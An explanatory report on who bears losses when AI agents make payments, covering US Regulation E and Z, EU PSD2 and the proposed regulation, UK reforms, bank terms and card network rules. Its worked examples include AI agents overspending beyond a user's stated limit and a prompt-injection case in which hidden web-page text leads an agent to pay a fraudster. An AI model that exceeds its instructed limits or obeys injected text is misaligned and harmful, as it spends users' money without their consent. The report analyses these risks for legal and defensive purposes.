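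Some AI agents connect through a digital key that only software can use. Such a key is probably still an access device, because the consumer chose to let the agent make payments and so, as the bank would argue, uses the key through the agent. The consumer could argue that the key is not an access device because the consumer cannot use it personally.

If a transfer is unauthorized, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. These are the limits when a thief has stolen a card or password:

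| When the consumer tells the bank | The most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus any later transfers that a report in time would have prevented |

The last row has no limit on the consumer's liability. A consumer who ignores statements for three months could lose $500 from the early thefts and another $3,000 that the thief took on day 75.

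The bank must prove that a transfer was authorized. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, it also cannot hold the consumer liable for an unauthorized transfer unless it had already explained the consumer's liability, how to report a problem and which days count as business days. Carelessness does not raise the limits on the consumer's liability, according to the National Law Review's summary of 2021 CFPB guidance.

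That guidance also covers consumers who reveal a password to a fraudster posing as their bank. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer who gives up account information because of fraud "has not furnished an access device", so the fraudster's transfers are unauthorized. The official interpretation of the regulation leads to the same result, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) notes that, on the regulation's plain words, such a consumer has arguably "furnished" the password.

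### Credit cards under Regulation Z

Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. The cardholder is responsible for a purchase by anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Regulation Z has no rule about furnishing the card.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* gives examples of express and implied authority. An instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each gives an AI agent express authority, which is one kind of actual authority. An instruction to place the regular grocery order every Sunday also gives it implied authority to make some choices, such as replacing an item that has sold out. The agent may have apparent authority too, because a shop that receives a valid card number from it has some reason to believe the cardholder allowed the purchase.

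Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade association for US retail banks, calls the question unclear at best. As with bank accounts, a cardholder who benefits from a purchase has a weaker claim. In a Connecticut case the association cites, a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account, and the court would not let the cardholder call that use unauthorized.

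Unlike Regulation E, Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, even if they authorized the payment. The card issuer must investigate, and if it sides with the cardholder, the seller usually bears the loss.

### Four ways to lose money

The association's white paper gives the example of asking an AI agent to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. Suppose a parent does this with an agent run by an outside company, and gives it both a bank password and a credit card. The table shows the parent's likely loss in each of four events, assuming the parent reports the problem at once and the shop offers no voluntary refund.

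| What happens | Likely loss from the bank account | Loss from the bank account if the opposing argument wins | Likely loss on the credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent buys a $1,400 laptop | $900 more than intended | $50, if the parent gives up the laptop | $900 more than intended |
| It buys a $480 laptop that can't run the school's software | $480 | $50, if the parent gives up the laptop | $0 to $480 |
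| Hidden text makes it pay a fraudster $2,000 | $2,000, but open to dispute | $50 | $0 |
| A thief steals the login details from its provider and takes $6,000 | $50 | $6,000 | $50 at most |

In the first event, the parent gave the AI agent access, so the bank owes nothing. The parent could argue that the agent had actual authority only up to $500, and that the exclusion cannot apply because it covers only access furnished to a person, which the agent is not. But if the agent isn't a person, the bank can answer that no person other than the parent initiated the payment. A parent who keeps the laptop has also received a benefit, which is another reason the payment doesn't count as unauthorized.

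The credit card probably gives no better result, because the shop had no reason to suspect a $500 limit. If the shop had received a signed mandate showing the limit, it would have more difficulty claiming that it believed the agent had authority.

The second event is worse for a parent who paid from the bank account, because the AI agent bought a laptop within its budget, as instructed. The parent would have to argue that the instruction included an unstated condition. Goodwin describes a similar dispute over a flight booking that meets all the traveler's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. That argument seems more promising against the AI agent's provider than against the bank, which had no part in choosing the flight.

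With the credit card, the parent can refuse the laptop and dispute the charge. The shop will reply that it delivered what the AI agent ordered, and buyers generally have no right to reject goods that match the order. Goodwin warns merchants to expect buyers who regret a purchase to claim a failure of acceptance or delivery. Some of these disputes will probably succeed anyway, particularly if the shop doesn't think $480 is worth contesting.

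Prompt injection is the hardest of the four cases. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to pay for the laptop by bank transfer, and the AI agent follows them and sends $2,000 to a fraudster. The bank will compare this to a scam in which a fraudster persuades a consumer to send the money themselves. Regulation E generally doesn't require a refund for such a scam, because the consumer initiated the transfer.

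The parent has a better reply here than in the first two events. According to NAFCU's *CFPB Issues Regulation E FAQs*, written for credit unions, the CFPB's examples of unauthorized transfers include those by a fraudster who gains access to a consumer's computer and watches the consumer type in login details. If an AI agent is a tool like a computer, a fraudster who hijacks it has arguably initiated the transfer. A bank would have trouble arguing that the hijacked agent was a trusted helper if it treats the agent as the consumer's tool when it overspends.

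The weakness in this argument is that the fraudster in the CFPB's example obtained the password. The author of the hidden text never had it and only influenced software that the parent had given access to the account. A bank will probably refuse the claim, and a court could rule for either side. If the hidden text had made the AI agent reveal the password, and its author had then used it to log in, the parent's case would be much stronger.

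The credit card is safer in this case because a fake shop never ships the laptop, so the parent can dispute the charge for non-delivery. The fraudster also can't claim to have believed that the AI agent had authority, because the fraudster planted the text that misled the agent.

The law fairly clearly treats the transfer in the fourth event as unauthorized. The exclusion covers transfers by the person to whom the consumer gave the password, and the parent never gave it to the thief. The CFPB treats transfers made with login details stolen in a data breach as unauthorized. The bank could object that the parent broke its rules by sharing the password, but if carelessness can't raise the parent's liability, breaking those rules shouldn't either. So the bank has to refund $5,950 if the parent reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and $5,500 if the parent takes a few weeks.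 On the credit card, the issuer would normally refund everything, because the card networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized charges, subject to some conditions.

The parent's AI agent may also choose how to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that AI agents looking for low fees may send payments through new systems, including ones that use cryptocurrency, where it is unclear whether Regulation E applies. If the agent saves the parent a $2 fee this way, the parent could lose the right to a $5,950 refund.

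### How banks responded in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Meta launched a personal AI assistant called Muse, which added to banks' worries that such software would start moving customers' money. By late October, major banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' online accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which draws on Axios reporting. In many cases customers had given the agent their username and password, against the bank's terms.

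JPMorgan Chase said on its third-quarter results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts until it had built its own tools to protect customers. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup doesn't let outside AI agents log in or make transactions on its digital platforms, although customers can still give some services read-only access to their data. Bank of America is limiting AI agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

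Banks then began changing their contracts. On October 27, JPMorgan changed its terms to bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details. A customer who lets an outside AI agent in anyway takes on all the risks and losses, even when the agent does something unintended. Citigroup updated its agreement in November. Colliander, citing TechCrunch, reports that Citigroup customers must bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked. PNC changed its terms the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

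Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. The bank reserves the right to block some AI agents but does not ban them outright. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank explains that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is firmer, stating that an AI agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026).

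Wells Fargo had already taken this approach to people. The May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for everything done by a delegate, someone they had appointed to use the account, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". The November terms treat software in much the same way. However, customers can use the bank's tools to limit what a delegate may do, and the bank enforces those limits, while the limits on an outside AI agent may exist only in the agent's own app.

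The most unusual term requires customers to withdraw an AI agent's access permission in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when they do.

### Whether a contract can move the loss

Consumers cannot waive the rights the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives them. Under the CFPB's 2021 guidance, banks also may not rely on agreements that modify or waive Regulation E's protections. The new terms therefore can't reduce the rights the Act guarantees, but they can restate the Act's own exceptions, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether a term restates an exception or would reduce a right.

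Wells Fargo's term probably changes nothing for the $1,400 laptop, since the parent would bear that loss under Regulation E anyway. The legal validity of Citigroup's reported term is much more doubtful when a hacker breaks into the AI agent's provider. Under Regulation E, the parent who reports promptly bears $50 of the $6,000 loss. A contract that made the parent bear all of it would remove a right to the other $5,950, and the Act forbids contracts from removing that right.

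The wording of Wells Fargo's term matters most for prompt injection, where it is unclear how Regulation E applies. A transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority, and the term treats the consumer as having both initiated and authorized it. The bank could argue that this isn't a waiver, because the customer agreed in advance to give the AI agent unlimited authority. But the customer gave that authority to the agent, not to whoever wrote the hidden text in the injected prompt. The agreement also took effect for anyone who kept using online banking after November 24, which is weak evidence that a particular customer meant to give such broad permission. If a fraudster initiated the transfer, treating it as the customer's own still looks like a waiver.

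The demand for proof also goes further than Regulation E, which requires the consumer to notify the bank but not to prove that they changed a setting in another company's app. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked in American Banker what happens if a customer has done everything right and can prove it, but the AI agent carries on. Under Regulation E, the bank bears the loss from any transfer the agent makes after the customer has notified the bank, but the customer bears it if they told only the agent, even if they can prove they did.

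The Wells Fargo and JPMorgan disclaimers both apply only as far as the law allows. That limit probably protects the terms from a claim that they are void, but customers have to work out for themselves what the law allows. A parent who reads that customers use AI agents entirely at their own risk may never ask for the $5,950.

Federal law also prohibits unfair, deceptive and abusive practices by banks, and even an unenforceable term could violate that ban if it discourages valid claims. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) gave a second-hand report that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly trying to make customers liable. In October, Albu reports, regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on access. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator can approve of keeping AI agents out of accounts and still object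 to how a bank divides the losses. Lawyers also expect lawsuits to test existing consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

The terms have more force against businesses. Wells Fargo's new section also covers business banking, and Regulation E protects only consumers.

### Who should pay

The banks' best argument is that a bank may see what an AI agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) puts it. The bank also didn't choose the agent, can't test it, and earns nothing from the company that sells it. If banks had to refund every purchase over a customer's private limit, a dishonest customer could have an agent buy a $1,400 laptop and then claim the limit was $500.

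The Consumer Bankers Association adds that many customers will turn to their bank whenever an AI agent makes a mistake, so banks would have to handle the complaints even where the law makes someone else bear the loss. It considers new legislation unlikely in the short term and perhaps unnecessary. It suggests that the industry consider private rules binding everyone involved, including AI developers and merchants, much as card network rules already bind banks and merchants. Such rules could add to consumers' rights, but under the CFPB's guidance a bank could not use them to provide less protection than Regulation E.

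Private rules would take time, and until then a consumer whose AI agent overspends has to try to recover the money from the agent's provider. The association's own white paper describes a symposium it held in 2025 on AI agents' payments, with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups. Participants doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against providers, because legal action is expensive and most online services use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions. They also did not expect consumers to negotiate better contracts.

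The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group that took part in the symposium, has argued for enforcing existing duties when companies use AI. It told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that creditors should be held accountable for explaining why they turn people down, as federal law already requires. Applied to payments, this approach would start from the bank's existing duty to prove that a transfer was authorized, and a contract term declaring it authorized would not count as proof. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals and not every click. People use AI agents to avoid making each decision themselves, but a bank that treats every payment as the customer's own decision assumes that they still do.

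Consumers have the better argument when a criminal is involved, because banks already run fraud detection, can delay a suspicious transfer, and can spread the losses over millions of customers. The AI agent's provider can best prevent losses from ordinary overspending, because it can build a hard limit into its product. Regulation E might apply to some providers directly. Its definition of a financial institution includes a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers, as the CFPB explains. An AI company that gave users its own payment card or wallet could therefore have to investigate errors and refund unauthorized transfers itself, though one that only stores the customer's bank password probably would not.

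Banks also have a commercial reason to keep AI agents out. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an AI agent could move spare cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $20,000 in checking would earn about $800 a year at 4%, compared with $20 at 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, according to figures Albu reports.

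The banks' safety concerns can still be sincere. Letting unknown software log in with a customer's full password is risky, and the bank would bear the losses from some thefts. But the bans also stop an AI agent from moving money to the customer's own savings account at another bank, which is one of the safer payments it could make but may be one of the most expensive for the customer's bank. Banks are also building their own AI assistants, and Citigroup's new terms on outside AI tools do not apply to its own AI agents.

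A bank could reduce the risk without banning AI agents. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes a panel at which one speaker urged banks to route AI agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules. For the parent, this could be a separate login that reaches only an account with $500 in it, like the dedicated accounts Robinhood offers for trading. If the account had no overdraft, the bank would refuse the payment for the $1,400 laptop, and the parent could lose no more than $500 to a prompt injection or a thief with that login. The limit wouldn't prevent the AI agent from buying the wrong laptop for $480.

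## An AI agent that pays in the European Union and the United Kingdom: strong customer authentication

US law mostly settles who bears the loss after an AI agent makes a bad payment. European law does this too, but it also prevents many such payments. It requires the payer, for most online payments, to prove their identity with two factors and approve the exact amount and payee. An AI agent cannot do this for a customer who is unavailable, so it can pay alone only if an exemption applies.

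### Consent and authentication

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) dates from 2015. Member states apply it through national laws, and the UK still has its own version, the Payment Services Regulations 2017.

PSD2 treats authorization and authentication as separate requirements. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in a form agreed with the bank. The payer can also consent through the shop or through a payment initiation service, a licensed company that starts transfers from customers' bank accounts. Consent may come well before the payment, so if the bank agreed, a customer could in principle consent on Monday to whatever an AI agent buys that week for up to €200.

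Strong customer authentication is the harder requirement. A bank must apply it when a customer accesses their account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. The customer needs at least two independent factors from the same three kinds that US bank regulators recognize. PSD2 calls them knowledge ("something only the user knows"), possession ("something only the user possesses") and inherence (a fingerprint, for example).

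An AI agent has no fingerprint, and once it has the customer's password, the password is no longer something only the customer knows. If the agent can also read the codes the bank sends to the customer's phone, it may still pass the bank's checks, but the customer has probably broken the rules by giving it that access. The law firm Ashurst points out that customers must take "all reasonable steps" to keep their credentials safe, and that banks' contracts usually restrict sharing them. It suggests that companies offering AI agents design their systems so that the agent never receives the credentials.

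### Dynamic linking and a customer who is asleep

For remote payments, PSD2 adds dynamic linking, which ties the payer's approval to one amount and one payee. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 requires the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee, then generate a code that is valid only for that combination.

Suppose a customer in Lyon tells an AI agent at 10 p.m. to buy a particular pair of running shoes from any reputable shop if the price falls below €100, and then goes to bed. At 3 a.m. the agent finds the shoes for €90 at a Dutch shop that the customer has never used.

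The customer could have authenticated at 10 p.m., but there was no amount or payee yet to link the approval to. When the AI agent has both at 3 a.m., the customer is asleep, so the bank's request sits on the customer's phone until morning. By then the offer may have ended.

An undecided price is a smaller obstacle than an undecided payee. A customer can approve an exact amount for a shop to block on a card, as hotels and car rental companies often ask, and the final charge can be lower. The customer could therefore approve up to €100 at one named shop before going to bed. A customer can also approve a batch of payments with a single authentication, but the authentication code then covers a fixed total and a fixed list of payees. Neither option lets the AI agent choose the shop later.

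Dynamic linking protects payers against malware that swaps the account number between approval and payment, and also helps against prompt injection. Hidden text on a web page might make the AI agent propose a €900 transfer to a stranger, but the customer would see the stranger's name and the amount before approving it. Payment routes that avoid this step lose that protection.

### Six routes that avoid authentication at the time of payment

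The delegated regulation exempts several kinds of payment from strong customer authentication, and payments initiated by the merchant fall outside the requirement. Exempt payments still need the customer's consent. Banks don't have to use the exemptions, and the customer's bank can always insist on authentication.

| Route | Main conditions | Does it cover the €90 shoes? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value payment | At most €30, with a cap on the total or number of payments since the customer last authenticated | No |
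| Trusted payee | The customer has already put the shop on a list at the bank | No |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and same payee each time | No |
| Low-risk transaction | At most €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate, and nothing unusual about the payment | Possibly |
| Secure corporate process | The payer is a business using a dedicated process that satisfies the national regulator | No |
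| Payment initiated by the merchant | The customer has given the shop standing permission to charge them | No |

**Low-value payments.** The shoes cost three times this exemption's €30 limit. The bank must also ask for authentication again once earlier exempt payments total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which of these two limits it has chosen to apply. Someone could try to split the bill into three payments of €30, as with the approval limits in the pump example. This would fit the wording of the exemption, but the shop would have to cooperate, and a bank that noticed would have good reason to demand authentication. The exemption suits an AI agent that buys train tickets or news articles.

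**Trusted payees.** This exemption has no limit on the amount. If the customer had put the Dutch shop on the bank's list, the AI agent could have bought the shoes at 3 a.m. without waking the customer, provided the bank offers such lists and allows the payment. Adding a shop requires strong customer authentication, so the AI agent can't do it alone. The list works much like the pump manufacturer's list of approved suppliers. It is probably the safest route for an AI agent, since a prompt injection could at worst cause an unwanted purchase from a shop the customer already trusts. But it doesn't cover unfamiliar shops, and finding bargains there is a large part of the reason for using an AI agent to shop.

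For recurring payments, the customer authenticates once, when setting up the series. Later payments are exempt only if the amount and the payee stay the same. A €12 monthly subscription qualifies, but a weekly grocery order doesn't, because its total varies.

**Low-risk transactions.** This is the only route that could cover the shoes. The largest payment that a provider may exempt depends on its fraud rate, which is the value of fraudulent remote payments as a share of all its remote payments of that type:

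| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A card provider that loses no more than €1.30 to fraud on every €1,000 could therefore exempt the €90 payment. To exempt a €110 payment, it would need a fraud rate less than half as high. The provider must also analyze each payment in real time and find no abnormal spending, unusual device or software, known fraud pattern or odd location. A 3 a.m. purchase from a new shop by a program running in a data center may fail several of these checks even though it is what the customer wanted.

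Providers also have a reason to be cautious, because a provider whose fraud rate stays too high for two quarters in a row loses the exemption at that level for all its customers. A wave of manipulated AI agents could therefore cost it far more than the fraud itself. But a bank that can recognize a customer's AI agent and learn its habits might come to treat a purchase at 3 a.m. as normal.

**Secure corporate processes.** This exemption doesn't apply to the customer, who is a consumer. A European equivalent of the pump manufacturer could use it for a treasury AI agent's payments of any amount, provided that the payment process is available only to businesses and the national regulator is satisfied that it is at least as secure as PSD2 requires. The exemption was written for corporate payment systems that send files directly to a bank. If an AI agent decides what goes into the file, the payment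 can be wrong even when the connection is secure.

PSD2 requires authentication when the payer initiates a payment. The EBA accepts that this requirement doesn't cover payments the merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, without the customer's involvement. The customer must still authenticate when giving the merchant permission online for these payments. A phone company that charges a different amount each month, for example, collects its payments this way.

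The Dutch shop has no such permission. But if a shop the customer knows offered its own AI agent, with a button marked "buy when the price falls below €100", the customer could authenticate at 10 p.m. and the shop could take the €90 at 3 a.m. The rules therefore restrict a buyer's AI agent more than a seller's, although a seller would have no reason to make its agent look for a better price elsewhere.

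### Who must refund a disputed payment

PSD2 requires the customer's bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless the bank has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The customer generally has 13 months to complain. The bank has to prove that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded, and a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment.

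How much the customer can lose depends on authentication:

| How the unauthorized payment went through | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| The bank did not require strong customer authentication | Nothing, unless the customer committed fraud |
| A thief used stolen credentials and passed authentication | €50, and often nothing |
| The customer deliberately or with gross negligence failed to protect the credentials | Everything |

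The last row describes a serious risk for anyone who gives an AI agent their password and access to their phone's codes. The bank's records will show a fully authenticated payment, and the bank can argue that the customer deliberately broke the duty to keep credentials safe. A customer whose agent impersonates them to pass authentication therefore has a weaker claim than if the bank had let the payment through under an exemption. US law protects consumers more here, because carelessness doesn't raise their liability for unauthorized transfers.

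A merchant or its payment provider that fails to accept strong customer authentication must compensate the customer's bank, so merchants have a reason to be careful about letting AI agents skip the check.

This matters only if the payment was unauthorized, and that is the hardest thing to establish when an AI agent paid. Suppose the AI agent buys a €140 pair instead. The customer can argue that they consented only to payments under €100. The bank can answer that the AI agent is the customer's tool and that the bank knew nothing about a limit. PSD2 has no equivalent of the US exclusion for people to whom the customer gave an access device, so the answer depends mainly on the form of consent the customer and the bank agreed on. If they agreed that the bank would accept any payment the AI agent submits, the bank should win. If they agreed on a €100 limit, which PSD2 allows them to set for a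 card or other payment instrument, the bank should not have let the payment through.

If the AI agent buys the right shoes at the right price, the payment is authorized and the bank owes nothing. EU consumer law still lets the customer cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though the customer may have to pay for the return. If the shoes are the wrong size, canceling is much simpler than arguing with a bank about consent. The right to cancel is little use if a prompt injection has led the AI agent to a fake shop, because a fraudster won't honor it.

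Customers can also claim a refund from their bank for an authorized payment that the merchant initiated, if their permission didn't state an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect. They have eight weeks to claim. This right could apply if a shop's AI agent charged €190 for the shoes.

### The proposed Payment Services Regulation

The EU plans to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The Commission proposed it in 2023. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its first-reading position on October 29, 2026, after a provisional agreement with the European Parliament. Further steps remain, so PSD2 still governs payments.

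The regulation would define merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), which PSD2 never does. Berryman (2026), who works in payment authentication, applies the Council's definition to AI agents in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*. Berryman argues that a customer who tells an AI agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment, so the merchant didn't initiate it.

Berryman's second argument concerns the mandate, meaning the customer's standing permission to take payments. The Council's text requires the customer to give this mandate to the payee, under an agreement between them. A customer who uses an AI agent typically gives permission to the agent and has no agreement with the shop. The text also waives authentication only for payments that happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

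The argument about the mandate is the stronger of the two. "Buy me this" is clearly the customer's request, but it is less clear who triggers the purchase when the customer tells the agent to buy the shoes if they ever fall below €100. The customer may have forgotten the instruction by the time the price drops, as people forget subscriptions, but even then the Dutch shop has no mandate.

In 3-D Secure, the system through which online shops ask card issuers to authenticate customers, a shop can send a request without the customer present and label it "other payment". Some shops may rely on this label, but Berryman warns that it only records what the sender calls the payment and does not affect the legal test. Card networks are also developing credentials for AI agents, but network rules cannot waive a requirement of EU law.

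In Berryman's reading, the remaining option is a standing mandate to the merchant itself, which the customer would have to authenticate if they set it up remotely with a payment provider involved. An AI company might try to use this option by becoming the merchant. It would buy the shoes from the Dutch shop with its own money and resell them to the customer, who would have given it a mandate to charge up to €100. The company would then have a seller's duties, including respecting the customer's 14-day right to cancel. A regulator might also decide that the arrangement was a way to evade authentication, particularly if the company bore no real risk as a seller.

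### Contracts that AI agents conclude

Payment law determines whether the €90 may leave the account. Contract and consumer law determine whether the customer has to keep the shoes, and they are just as unclear about AI agents. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, for example, an online shop must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay, usually with a button labeled to that effect. If the shop fails to do this, the consumer isn't bound. When an AI agent clicks the button at 3 a.m., it is debatable whether the consumer has acknowledged anything. The directive also requires shops to give consumers certain information before they buy, but an AI agent may read that information without passing it on to the consumer.

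The AI Act doesn't fill this gap. It bans some manipulative and exploitative AI techniques, but it sets no specific requirements for contracts that software concludes by itself, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, is the obvious place for such requirements, but when planning it, the Commission concentrated on other problems. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* lists manipulative website design, influencer marketing, addictive products and unfair personalization, along with a review of the information that businesses must give consumers before certain contracts. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reports that the legal scholar Christoph Busch criticized this agenda for paying little attention to AI agents that buy things for consumers.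 Busch wanted the Act to regulate these agents explicitly, both to protect consumers and to let the companies that build them know which contracts are valid.

The Act is still a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council can change it. The European Commission is also working on voluntary measures. It published a study of autonomous contracting in November 2025 and scheduled two webinars for December 2026, one of them on model contract terms. Model terms could help two businesses whose AI agents trade with each other, but a consumer buying shoes cannot negotiate the shop's terms.

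### The UK's plans to replace the rules

A customer in Leeds would face much the same obstacles as the one in Lyon, because the UK's authentication rules come from PSD2. Those rules may soon change. In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether AI agents' payments need new or different regulation. Payment Expert (2026) called this the FCA's most concrete commitment on the subject so far, since the regulator had previously preferred to apply existing rules to new technology.

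The Treasury went further in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on July 14. It acknowledged that the 2017 regulations "were designed before the development of AI" and may not fully accommodate AI agents, and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. Firms had until October 6 to respond, according to the law firm Linklaters.

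The government had already committed to revoking the regulations on strong customer authentication, so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. An earlier review had found that the technical standards reduced fraud but made paying too cumbersome. A rule based on outcomes might let a bank accept a customer's evening instruction as approval for a purchase at 3 a.m., as long as the bank kept fraud low. The consultation proposes no specific rule for AI agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, expects new rules on consent and authorization, because the present ones "were designed for human-initiated payments". It also sees a need for clear rules on who pays for losses from fraud or an AI agent's mistakes.

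The part of the consultation on variable recurring payments may matter more to AI agents, although it isn't about them. These payments let a customer approve a series of bank transfers whose amounts and timing can change. The government plans a legal right of access for them, which could require a bank to let a payment initiation service lodge a mandate for such a series. The customer in Leeds could then authenticate once, with a limit of perhaps £100 per payment, and an AI agent could work within it. This would solve the problem of the open price, but it would solve that of the open payee only if the mandate could cover shops that the agent chooses later.

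Unlike EU rules, UK rules have since October 2024 required banks to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. The UK rules cover transfers the customer authorized, but they are written for fraud that deceives a person. If hidden text deceives an AI agent while the customer is asleep, the bank could argue that nobody was tricked, and the customer could reply that the fraudster tricked them through their software. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects the existing liability and reimbursement rules to worry payment firms that let customers pay through AI agents.

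The UK also lets a bank delay a payment for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud and needs time to contact the customer. A bank that suspects fraud in an AI agent's unusual 3 a.m. payment can therefore wait until the customer wakes up.

### What the Financial Conduct Authority asks of firms

The FCA has told firms to prepare without waiting for new legislation. On its page of November 24, 2026, it asks them to consider whether to take payments ordered by an AI agent or made from a digital wallet the agent controls, and what liabilities they would then face. As Albu reports, firms should also work out how to tell when they are dealing with an AI agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong.

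The page poses these as questions and doesn't say which payments a firm should refuse. A bank can't easily answer the first because the UK has no definition of an AI agent's identity, as the Mills Review for the FCA found, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The review says firms should be able to verify both the person who grants authority and the AI agent that uses it, and it warns that private standards may not work with one another. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the FCA intends to develop a framework covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

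AI companies may need the FCA's permission to operate. The FCA warns that a business isn't exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. An app that compares shoe prices needs no financial license. If its maker adds a feature that starts payments from the customer's bank account, the maker may well be offering a regulated payment service. The FCA expects some products to become regulated in this way after launch.

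The FCA has published separate guidance for consumers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes two of the ways the guidance suggests giving an AI agent authority: approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. The guidance also encourages consumers to find out beforehand what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong. Approving each transaction fits the current authentication rules well, but preset limits fit them only where an exemption applies. The FCA is therefore describing an option that many customers can't yet use for a €90 purchase.

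The FCA's work on good and poor practice also covers limits. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on December 1, draws its examples from supervision, contact with the industry and firms' tests in the FCA's AI Lab. The regulator says that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). As with company wires, a limit works best if the bank enforces it. If a customer sets a €100 limit only in the AI agent's instructions and the agent spends €140, the customer may struggle to prove that the limit existed.

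If a UK bank refused all payments from AI agents as a precaution, as some US banks have done, the refusal could conflict with the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether the duty effectively requires banks to accommodate such payments if customers want to make them. The duty also requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm, which includes a manipulated AI agent emptying a customer's account. A bank could probably meet both requirements by accepting AI agents under a separate login with a low limit, but the FCA has not said that this would be enough.

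## Card network rules for purchases by AI agents

Besides payment law, card purchases fall under rules that Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks write themselves. Visa's rules already mention AI agents, whereas no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK deals specifically with their purchases, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). (Chargeflow handles card disputes for merchants.)

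### How a private rulebook binds a shop

A card payment depends on a chain of contracts. The network contracts with the issuer, the bank that issued the card, and with the acquirer, the bank or payment firm that handles the shop's card payments. The issuer contracts with the cardholder, and the acquirer contracts with the shop. Visa says its rulebook governs its client financial institutions, and it refers shops to their agreement with their acquirer. Shops must still follow the rules, because the acquirer's contract requires it and they can't take cards without an acquirer.

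Card networks can change their rules without legislation. The law firm FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's public rules expressly covered AI agents by April 2026, and Visa issued another edition on October 24. By contrast, the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Cardholders have no contract with the network and cannot vote on its rules.

### Running shoes for under $120

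Visa requires an AI agent to have the cardholder's consent, and the computers at the shop and the bank need a way to check it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open technical standard for doing so. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an AI agent may buy and within what limits. If anyone changes a mandate after signing, the signature no longer matches.

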